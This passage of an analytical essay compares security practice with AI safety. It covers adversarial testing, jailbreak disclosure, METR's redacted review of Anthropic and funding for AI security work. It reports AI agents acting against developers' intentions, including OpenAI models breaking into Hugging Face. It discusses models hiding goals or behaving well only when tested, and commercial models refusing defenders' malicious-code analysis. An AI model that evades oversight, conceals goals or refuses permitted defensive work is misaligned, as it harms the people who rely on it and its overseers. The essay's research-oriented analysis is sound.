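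In elspood's experience, how strongly an organisation's leaders supported security work best predicted how many security flaws its software had. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a flaw as closed without fixing it. The lesson about leadership also applies to AI companies and doesn't depend on any theory about optimisers, because people run both kinds of organisation.

elspood is less convincing on mathematical proof, which the essay treats as both necessary for assurance and impossible. The impossibility result it cites, the halting problem, shows that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and have done so for the core of an operating system called seL4. The greater difficulty for alignment is that nobody can yet write down, in a form a proof could use, what it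 would mean for an AI to have acceptable goals.

This experience leads elspood to conclude that people should expect an unaligned superintelligence to cause total annihilation by default. Two decades of insecure websites show that complex software nearly always has flaws that a determined person can find, and that even companies with good reasons to remove them often fail. This evidence doesn't establish elspood's conclusion. The implications of such flaws for alignment depend on whether anything will be searching for them.

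### Networks that tolerate mistakes

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a serious security hole, and a rocket whose fuel tanks suddenly double in size will explode. Neural networks are much more forgiving. Developers can often double a model's size or rearrange some of its parts, and it still works.

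Pope also argues that training a model to have good values involves no adversary. A security measure that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. If an alignment technique produces a model with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but notes that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. A sufficiently misaligned AI would be an adversary, but that possibility doesn't make today's research adversarial, and the sensible aim is to avoid creating such an AI.

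Pope thinks good values don't require perfect resistance to manipulation. Enough pain or exhaustion could make almost any decent person behave badly, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. Decent people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI could learn to do the same. Pope also suggests that a parenting book based on the security mindset, with advice on provably ensuring that your children have exactly the goals you intend, would be terrible.

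Two problems weaken the argument from tolerance. A network that survives random damage can still fail when an attacker chooses the input, as image classifiers do when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. Tolerance also preserves whatever the network has learned, including a mistaken goal. A model that still writes good code after its developers remove a few of its parts may also keep any bad behavior it learned.

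The argument about adversaries is better, but it leaves out the training process. Gradient descent isn't an adversary, but it will exploit a faulty reward model as reliably as one would. Pope advises not rewarding an AI for bad actions, but cautions that this isn't easy because modern methods often use learned reward functions whose exact workings nobody knows. Pope and FAR.AI nearly agree on this point and differ mainly over how bad the resulting mistakes will be.

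The two sides also disagree about whether natural selection is a good analogy for AI training. Pope argues that evolution shaped only the human learning process and could not directly adjust what people came to value, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's behaviour directly. On this view, people's indifference to having as many descendants as possible is weak evidence about AI training. The argument weakens the main historical example of training that produces the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will produce the intended goal.

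If each training run independently has a 99 per cent chance of producing a safe model, the chance that at least one of 50 runs produces a dangerous model is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how dangerous the model is and whether its developers would notice. They could hardly measure the 99 per cent figure if dangerous models behaved well during tests.

### Demonstrated failures and imagined ones

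The writer lc makes a different complaint in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, that people who talk about the security mindset have left out one of the security profession's best customs. The title comes from a rude slogan meaning "produce a proof of concept or leave." Under this custom, someone who argues that a product has a flaw gets no credit, however persuasive the argument, until somebody has made the product, or at least a toy version of it, fail.

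The custom corrects a bias towards alarming predictions. People soon forget the companies that weren't attacked and the warnings that came to nothing, so a researcher can gain a reputation for foresight by listing everything that might go wrong. Warnings also raise the demand for security researchers. And competent defenders think about attacks too, but inexperienced attackers often overlook the details that prevent an attack from working. lc compares the result to a chess player who "sees ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board, and loses by defending against them.

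lc illustrates this with a programmer in the 1980s and a partygoer who warns that the language C makes memory errors easy. If the two merely discuss it, they agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked. If the programmer demands a demonstration, the partygoer spends eight weeks producing one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and helps to choose a defence against a real attack. A more skilful attacker still gets past it in lc's story. lc also criticises both characters for lacking the security mindset, because they never consider changing the language or its compiler so that memory errors can't happen. So lc accepts the mindset but wants evidence to discipline it.

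Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later made a similar charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), saying that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is still fair when applied to the 2017 dialogues, in which Yudkowsky wrote both sides and his fictional expert wins every exchange.

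The obvious reply to lc is that some demonstrations are unacceptable. One reader, in a later review of the post, said that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that people with arguments but no demonstration should admit they are unsure. Arbital has its own version of lc's rule, which is to ask anyone who claims expertise in AI safety what flaws they have found in other people's proposals. But the flaws in question are often in idealised mathematical designs and may not appear in a system that somebody can build.

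Researchers now have more evidence than they did when lc wrote. METR has documented dozens of cases in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI's models have broken into another company. These cases meet lc's standard for the claim that capable models look for ways around their restrictions, but not for the claim that a future model will conceal a hostile goal until no one can stop it, which still rests largely on argument.

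### A million good trials

Suppose a developer gives a new model a million randomly chosen tasks and it behaves well in every one. If the tasks resemble ordinary use, this is strong evidence that it will rarely fail in ordinary use. If the true failure rate were three in a million, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5 per cent, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. A popular product could still fail many times a day.

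An adversarial tester would first ask how the model behaves when someone chooses tasks to make it fail. Random tasks would almost certainly miss a backdoor's trigger, for example. A skilled person who spends a month looking for a failure, with full knowledge of the model's safeguards, would provide better evidence than another million random tasks.

The tester would also ask who or what judged the model's behavior to be good. If the reward model used in training also graded the trials, the new model may have learned to give answers that the reward model wrongly scores as good, and a million trials graded the same way would not reveal the error. People could check for this by re-grading a sample of the answers. It is harder to check whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If it could, the trials show how it behaves under observation, and running more of them would not show how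 it behaves otherwise.

Pope could fairly answer that most models have no backdoor or hidden goal, and that a tester can always think of one more way a model could fail. lc would want the tester to produce an actual failure, or at least estimate how likely one is. Both answers help the developer decide when to stop testing. But Pope isn't worried because, in Pope's view, training usually creates no adversary. A million random trials can't show whether it has created one this time, since a model hiding its goals would pass them too, so the developer needs an adversarial tester to find out.

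A developer with the full security mindset would also ask what happens if the tester misses something, and would limit what the model can access regardless of the results of the million trials. Such limits are much harder to apply to a model that does a company's research, because its work often requires the same access that would let it cause serious harm.

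## Where security and safety measures work against each other

A developer that keeps more secrets is harder to steal from but harder for outsiders to check. Safeguards that keep criminals from using a model can also hinder the people defending against those criminals. A government that protects AI companies from foreign spies gains power over those companies. Security engineers have faced versions of all these problems, and in the reporting of software flaws they have found a way for openness to improve security.

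### Secret evidence about risk

In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a company could develop models with dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards. METR called its access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It interviewed staff and saw the company's forecasts, figures on training runs and computing power, and test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from the use of AI.

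METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for this conclusion, in order to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of various bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Outsiders deciding how much to worry would particularly want to check that analysis.

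Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it is dangerous for a careless rival to steal research ideas, it is also dangerous for METR to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of the information is commercially sensitive. This is a weaker reason, because withholding such information protects the company's profits but not necessarily the public. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

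Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes the best argument for publishing in a personal essay from September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra points out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so researchers at one company learn how another aligns or monitors its models mainly from what it publishes. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, also need the evidence to help write safety standards. Publishing it would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

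Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. A report detailed enough for a competitor to copy a monitoring method could also let that competitor copy a training method, so it makes sense to ask whether each piece of evidence shows how a developer improves its models or how well it controls them. METR's assessment was an unusually hard case because the speed of research was both the risk and the trade secret. A report on how often agents evade their monitors would give a rival much less help in building a stronger model.

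Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an easier case. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Publishing the company's doubt in August seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. The public learned of it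 only because METR had read the private version.

### Letting outsiders check the evidence

Since October, METR has done some of this work inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance. It also decides what belongs in those categories, which gives it a conflict of interest. An arbiter with access to the disputed material could settle disagreements without publishing it.

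Keeping the evidence on the company's premises is more secure, because every outside reviewer is another place to steal it from. A state that couldn't get into Anthropic might well try its evaluators next. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It has six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames, and lets only the people evaluating a model see its output. METR (2026) nevertheless reported two near misses in August. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public models and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

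Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR asks its staff not to comment on AI companies from private knowledge and, outside official statements, to avoid even saying that no company is close to a particular capability. These rules sensibly protect secrets, but they also mean that the outsiders who know most about a risk are among those least free to discuss it.

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR's later criticism of the August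 risk report is some evidence of independence. But an evaluator that a company can shut out still has a reason to be careful about criticising that company, and only a legal right of access would remove that reason. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in private. That seems right, as long as the committee can keep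 the report confidential. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, similarly wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

A secure reading room, where committee members would read the report without phones and leave without copies, could reduce the risk of a leak. This works well for long tables of figures but less well for a research trick that a reader can remember, so the company might still want to hold back a few passages. Most politicians would also need help judging whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

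That help could come from cleared reviewers, scientists whom a government has vetted and who would face legal penalties for leaking. If the committee chose them, they could repeat METR's analysis on the full evidence and report publicly whether they agreed. Other people still could not check the reasoning, but they would no longer depend on a single group that works inside the company with its permission.

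Structured access lets reviewers use data or a model without being able to copy it. A reviewer might run a calculation on several years of Anthropic's internal test scores and take away only the rate of improvement. Structured access could also help when reproducing a test requires a model's weights, which Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said may be necessary. A company could run the reviewer's test on its own machines and return the results without releasing the weights. The reviewer would still have to trust that the company had supplied the right model and complete data. Embedded evaluators could check that, so the two arrangements work better together than alone.

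### Refusals that hinder defenders

Hugging Face ran into a different conflict while investigating the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that staff first tried to analyse the attacker's activity with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own computers, and did work in hours that would usually take days.

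The disclosure did not name the commercial models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that Hugging Face had later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

A developer would understandably block such requests, because an investigator who pastes in malicious code and asks what it does sends much the same text as a criminal who wants to reuse it. Saying that the request is for defence doesn't distinguish the two, since a criminal can say that too. Anthropic also had a particular reason to be strict, because a jailbreak had led to the export controls that took Fable offline in June. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

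The refusals still put the defender at a disadvantage. Attackers can choose their tools in advance and ignore every usage policy, while a company under attack has only hours to find a tool that works. If an open-weight model can do the job, both sides will switch to it when a commercial model refuses, and the delay hurts the defender more. A refusal protects the public much better when no open-weight model can do what the commercial model can, but it also hurts defenders more, because they have no alternative.

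Developers can reduce this problem by checking who the user is, instead of relying only on what the user types. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.1, which it reserves for vetted users. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for defensive security work with less interference from safeguards. An attacker who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges, so providers need to guard these accounts and record how people use them.

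Vetting also has to happen before an attack. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when a company is unlikely to get a new application approved. Many small firms will never think to apply. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would do for organisations without expensive servers. Another replied that four small workstations could run GLM-5.2. Many companies could afford that setup, but few are likely to have it ready in advance.

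### National security and concentrated power

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how an American model attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in its defence. This fits badly with a view of AI as a contest between the United States and China. A ban on Chinese models on national security grounds would probably have slowed the investigation.

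Farlow, who wants more attention to the security of AI products, compares the national-security view of AI with the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Governments wanted a way to read encrypted messages, arguing that strong encryption would stop them from listening to suspected criminals even with a warrant. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Under any such arrangement, criminals and foreign spies may gain the access meant for officials, so a measure intended to protect the country could have made everyone's communications less secure.

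Farlow can imagine similar arguments for compulsory monitoring of AI, government access to models, restrictions on open-weight models, and central control of computing power. If governments treat AI as a source of national strength, they may also press companies to release systems faster and accept more risk. Farlow, who used to work for Australia's signals intelligence agency, thinks governments have a proper role in AI security and that some of these measures may prove justified.

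The comparison is strongest for government access. A hidden channel that let officials direct a company's models would be a backdoor in the same sense as one in a tampered model, and anyone who discovered it could use it. The comparison is much weaker for the protection of weights. The Clipper chip would have weakened a product that ordinary people relied on, whereas guarding a data centre better doesn't make anyone's chatbot easier to manipulate. Farlow's objection to protecting weights is mainly about attention and money, since a government that thinks of AI security as keeping models from China may neglect the hospital or bank whose chatbot follows strangers' instructions.

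Strict secrecy can also concentrate power. RAND's higher security levels restrict who can access the weights and who understands a whole research technique. These measures make spying harder, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice an executive or an official misusing a powerful model. Employees who did notice might break the law by telling anyone outside the company. Giving a model a secret loyalty would also be easier in a company where nobody expects to know what colleagues are doing.

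The case for involving the government is still strong if a developer has to stop another state from stealing a model. RAND and Nevo both expected SL5 to need government help, and no company can buy what an intelligence agency knows about foreign spies and the software flaws they have found. People who reject any government involvement therefore have to accept that the most capable states may be able to steal the weights, or argue that this would do little harm.

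A government can help protect a model without controlling how the company uses it. Counterintelligence officers could vet staff and test defences while separate examiners, answerable to a legislature, looked at what the model was for and who could give it orders. The examiners would need clearance and a legal right to enter the company's premises. Access rules should apply to executives and officials as well as engineers, and employees should have a protected way to report misuse to someone outside the chain of command. These checks are much easier to build in from the start than to add once a small group controls both the model and the information about it.

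### Reporting flaws before publishing them

Security engineers keep some flaws secret, but only for a while. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately. The maker confirms and repairs the flaw, and then the finder or the maker publishes the details. The finder commonly sets a deadline, often about 90 days, and publishes after it even if the maker has done nothing. The delay protects users while the maker prepares a repair, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Publication tells customers why they need to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

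Many companies encourage such reports with a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. People who look for flaws also need legal protection, because testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. A company can offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes bringing these practices to AI. Researchers would report AI flaws on standard forms and follow rules for how to conduct their tests. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and give the people who find them a safe harbour. A further system would pass reports on to everyone a flaw might affect.

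Private reporting and legal protection carry over to AI with little change. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it removes one of the main risks for an honest tester. Developers also need to keep their automated systems from banning these testers. The American agencies' advice on distillation is to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but a researcher running thousands of tests could easily fit that description.

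Confirming an AI flaw takes more work than confirming most software bugs. A model may give a dangerous answer to a request once and refuse it the next nine times, so a useful report has to include the number of attempts, the success rate, and the exact version and settings of the model. Developers often change models and their filters, so a flaw may no longer appear a few days after it was found. A standard report form helps the developer tell a flaw it has fixed from one it failed to reproduce.

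Repair is the hardest part of coordinated disclosure to apply to AI models. The practice is based on the assumption that publishing a flaw does little harm once the maker has fixed it and customers have updated. Jailbreaks are rarely fixed that completely, so publishing a jailbreak's exact wording after 90 days could help attackers for much longer than publishing an ordinary software bug. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

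A flaw may also affect several companies at once. Longpre and colleagues point out that jailbreaks can transfer between providers' systems, so a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed when the details come out. Security engineers face the same problem when many products share a piece of code, but they can usually look up which products contain it. Finding out which models share a weakness learned in training requires testing them, so a central body that could pass a report to every major developer would be useful.

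When a flaw has no reliable repair, it would make sense to publish only part of the finding. The public could learn what kind of failure occurred, which models it affected, how often the attack worked and what the developer did about it. Other developers and trusted researchers could also receive the exact wording of the prompt. OpenAI's 2025 bug bounty for GPT-5's biological safeguards was more restrictive. It offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all of its test questions, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping the wording secret is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but a complete ban on discussing the results would also remove the pressure that a publication deadline puts on the developer.

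That pressure is weakest for models a developer uses only internally. Outsiders can't test such a model, so only the developer can find its flaws, and nobody else can threaten to publish them. Embedded evaluators could find flaws instead. But under Anthropic's current terms, they can't publish the details of a flaw if the company decides those details fall into a protected category, no matter how long the flaw takes to fix.

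## How attention is spread across the overlaps

People may call a problem neglected because few people work on it, it gets little money, or few papers cover it. They may also mean that it gets too little attention for the harm it could cause. Whether a problem looks neglected can depend on the measure. Backdoors in AI models are a popular subject of academic research, so a count of papers would make tampering look well covered. But according to *Key problems in AI infrastructure* (2026), tampering has not become prominent in Washington.

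Comparing effort with potential harm is the most useful measure but the hardest to apply. Fifty people may be far too few if their work could prevent a catastrophe, but too many if a determined state or a very capable AI would get past whatever they built.

### Chaver's count of people

*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, published some time between October 2025 and mid-February 2026, estimates how many people work on each area where security bears on advanced AI. Abbey Chaver, who wrote it, works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety. She listed the organisations active in each area and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects, leaving out work that depends heavily on machine learning research, such as studying models' internals. She describes the investigation as relatively shallow and the opinions as her own.

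| Area | Example of the work | Contributors | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 into practice | 30–40 | Yes |
| Integrity of models | Filtering training data and recording its origin | 30–50 | Yes |
| Authorisation to prevent misuse | Identity checks, safeguards built into chips | 2–10 | Yes |
| Verification of computing use | Checking what a data centre is training or running | 20–30 | Yes |
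| Red-teaming | Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses | 200 | No |
| Safe use of untrusted AI workers | Detailed permissions for AI agents | 5–15 | Yes |
| Rogue deployments | Monitoring networks, planning a response | 1–5 | Yes |
| Cyber evaluations | Testing how well models can hack | 70–80 | No |
| Incidents in the wild | Recognising and reporting them | 5–10 | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Rewriting old code in a safer language | 150–200 | No |
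| AI-generated code | Proving the code correct | 120–150 | No |
| Epistemic security | Watermarking AI output, tracing digital evidence | 150–200 | No |

Chaver's shortlist has five neglected problems, which take up six rows because the table separates theft from tampering. The ranges for these rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, and she gives the total as about 120. The ranges for the areas she left off the list add up to between 695 and 840. If nobody appears in two rows, roughly one in every seven or eight contributors works on the shortlisted problems. Many of the 120 do so only part of the time, and Chaver puts their combined effort at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, which averages between a third and a half of a full working week per person.

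Authorisation to prevent misuse, one of the shortlisted problems, means controlling who can use a powerful model and for what, even when the model no longer runs on its developer's servers. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a follow-up to the shortlist, suggests that chips or data centres could run safety checks on stolen and open-weight models.

Compute verification means checking what large numbers of AI chips are doing. If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Inspectors might use sensors that measure a data centre's power use, or devices that monitor its network. This equipment would have to resist tampering by the inspected government, and it would reveal nothing about data centres that the government had kept hidden.

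Chaver considers red-teaming, cyber evaluations and the defence of critical infrastructure well supplied with people, money and awareness compared with the problems on her shortlist. Even so, the 200 people working on critical infrastructure are not many for the world's power grids and water systems. She left recognising and reporting incidents off the shortlist although it has only five to ten contributors, fewer than several of the problems she included, so she did not simply choose the smallest areas.

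The smallest estimates are also the least stable. If one company assigned five people to work on rogue deployments, the number of people on the problem would at least double.

Chaver also found that attention varies by stage of work. She describes three stages: a research organisation defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and companies adopt it because of sales, industry standards or law. Location verification, a way to check where an AI chip is, got through all three. The think tank IAPS promoted the idea, the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Most proposals don't get that far. Chaver considers policy research the most mature stage. She says that organisations outside the AI companies that could build the solutions are often missing, which means some of the 120 people are writing about problems that nobody has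 yet been hired to fix.

### One in 100,000

In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), Farlow asks why more of the world's "5 million or so" cybersecurity professionals do not seem to care about AI safety. The industry body ISC2 put the number at 5.5 million in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic*. If the equivalent of 50 people work full-time on Chaver's shortlist, that is about one for every 100,000 security professionals.

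If one in every 10,000 security professionals moved to the shortlisted problems, that would add 500 people, ten times the present effort. But their employers would find them hard to replace. The security workforce grew by only 0.1 per cent in 2024, and MeriTalk's *ISC2 report cyber experts say they need skills more than headcount* reports that 59 per cent of respondents in 2025 had critical or significant skills shortages in their teams. Many recruits would also need to learn about AI. 80,000 Hours describes the combination of security skills and AI expertise as relatively rare even inside frontier companies.

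The ratio also makes the effort look smaller than it is. Chaver calls a security job at a frontier developer the most direct way to work on these problems, but outsiders can't easily count the people in these jobs. Anthropic's security team had a few dozen members in early 2024 and planned to double. That team alone could have been larger than her estimate of 30 to 40 people working to prevent weight theft, so she can't have counted everyone whose work protects weights. She also says she probably missed research that isn't public, which would include secret work by intelligence agencies. If the true figure were 1,000 full-time workers, the ratio would be one in 5,000, which is still small but 20 times larger.

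The rest of the security profession is also relevant. Only five of the 38 ways to steal weights in RAND's catalogue are specific to AI. An engineer who fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system may help protect a frontier model without thinking about AI, but wouldn't appear in Chaver's count.

The effort looks much larger when compared with the AI safety field, which had very roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Fifty full-time equivalents would be about one in 22 of those. For a funder dividing an AI safety budget, that comparison is more useful than one with the whole security profession.

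### Importance and tractability

Headcounts don't show whether more people or money would help, but O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about this in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded.

For each area, the researchers rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, about importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, about tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

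| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 34 |
| Defence against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
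| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |

Access control tied for third on importance, ahead of cyber evaluations, but ranked 39 places below them when importance was multiplied by tractability. Access control scored about 13.1 (4.75 × 2.75), while cyber evaluations scored about 19.1 (4.50 × 4.25). Weight security and cyber evaluations had the same importance score, so their overall scores differ only because of tractability.

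A low tractability score here means only that $10 million wouldn't achieve much in two years. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, so $10 million would hardly pay for the planning. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for supply chains and confidential computing. This narrow meaning of tractability also partly reconciles their results with Chaver's argument that security problems are well defined and that many of the techniques already exist. A company may know exactly how to shield a building and still need years and a lot of money to do it.

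The rankings are fragile because only four to seven people rated each of these security areas. If one of the four who rated access control had scored its tractability one point higher, the area would have risen from 44th to 34th. Experts also disagreed about data centre security more than about almost any other area. Some may have favoured their own specialities, though that would explain the high importance scores more easily than the low tractability scores.

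The definition of importance also affects the result for jailbreaks and prompt injection. An attack that leaks one company's files is serious for that company but falls far short of 100 deaths or $10 billion. Security managers at hospitals or banks might well have ranked prompt injection near the top.

O'Brien and colleagues think evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance, whereas Chaver thinks cyber evaluations are relatively well supplied. Both can be right, since Chaver compares cyber evaluations with other security work, while O'Brien and colleagues compare dangerous-capability evaluations with the harm they could help prevent.

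### Money

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI. Coefficient Giving published the comparison to attract more donors and didn't report how much of the AI money went to security. Its examples of past grants include work at RAND and the Center for New American Security on protecting model weights and controlling AI hardware.

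Evaluations have received some large grants. O'Brien and colleagues cite $25 million from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. That is two and a half times the $10 million they asked their experts to imagine spending on a whole area.

Farlow recalls that there was no grant funding for AI security when she founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023. By mid-2026 the main shortage was of people who could spend money well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. According to the post, most of this money is on hold while a tiny number of advisers find and check projects. The philanthropists have not yet granted the money, and Coefficient Giving has a reason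 to stress the shortage because it is hiring grantmakers. Still, if even a tenth of the money arrives, lack of funds will no longer be a good explanation for why only five people work in an area.

Philanthropy is also a poor guide to total spending on protecting model weights, because developers pay for most of that themselves. It is a better guide for compute verification, which benefits governments and the public more than any one company. Chaver's shortlist may change the funding pattern it describes, because Coefficient Giving and its main donor provide a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and the post invites people who want to work on the five problems to apply for grants.

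### Stolen models or vulnerable products

Farlow worries that efforts to prevent theft will draw attention away from vulnerable AI products. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), she writes that people in AI safety who take an interest in security mostly want to stop China from stealing American companies' models.

Chaver's figures of 200 people in red-teaming and only 30 to 40 working on theft can be consistent with Farlow's claim, because she is describing what people in AI safety talk about, and a subject can dominate conversation while few people work on it. The two tasks also differ in size. Only a few companies have frontier weights to protect, while there are more AI products in use than 200 red-teamers can test. Farlow has a commercial interest in this question because she sells training in securing such products, but her concern about scale is reasonable.

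### Changes during 2026

Chaver's estimate that one to five people work on rogue deployments is almost certainly too low now. She finished her count before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At the time, she called the security of systems against rogue AI "very neglected" and thought people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on it. Since the break-in, OpenAI has moved staff to security and expanded its monitoring, and an outside security firm has helped investigate.

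There were signs of growth before July. The SL5 Task Force more than doubled in size between May 2025 and March 2026, and a conference on AI control, the study of how to use untrusted models safely, drew 200 people in April. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring also more than doubled in 2026, but that count runs to mid-November, so it includes months after the break-in. None of these figures can directly replace any of Chaver's, because a task force participant may give it an hour a week and most people at a conference have other jobs.

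The gap has therefore probably narrowed for theft and misbehaving AI agents, which now cause trouble for AI companies themselves. We see much less evidence that it has narrowed for the other shortlisted problems. In spring 2026, *Key problems in AI infrastructure* still described only some small groups working on compute verification. It called the main project to build safeguards into chips "quite early stage" and said that manufacturers might have to redesign the chips to make it work.

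## Why the two communities have engaged so unevenly

People in AI safety were trying to hire security experts years before AI agents began breaking into companies. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, started looking for a full-time specialist to advise its staff and the organisations it supported. It had found nobody by June 2019, when two of its staff publicly urged people who worried about global catastrophes to train in information security.

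### Attempts to bring them together

In *Information security careers for GCR [global catastrophic risk] reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) explained why Open Philanthropy's search for security experts had been so hard. Good candidates had many interesting jobs to choose from, some with seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy was offering an odd mix of duties that would do little for a career in security. Its staff also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and they were wary of hiring the wrong person, who would learn the weaknesses of several organisations at once. Open Philanthropy tried a few consultants, but none met its needs. In the comments, Zabel and Muehlhauser added that few experienced experts had readily adapted their usual thinking to the threats that worried Open Philanthropy.

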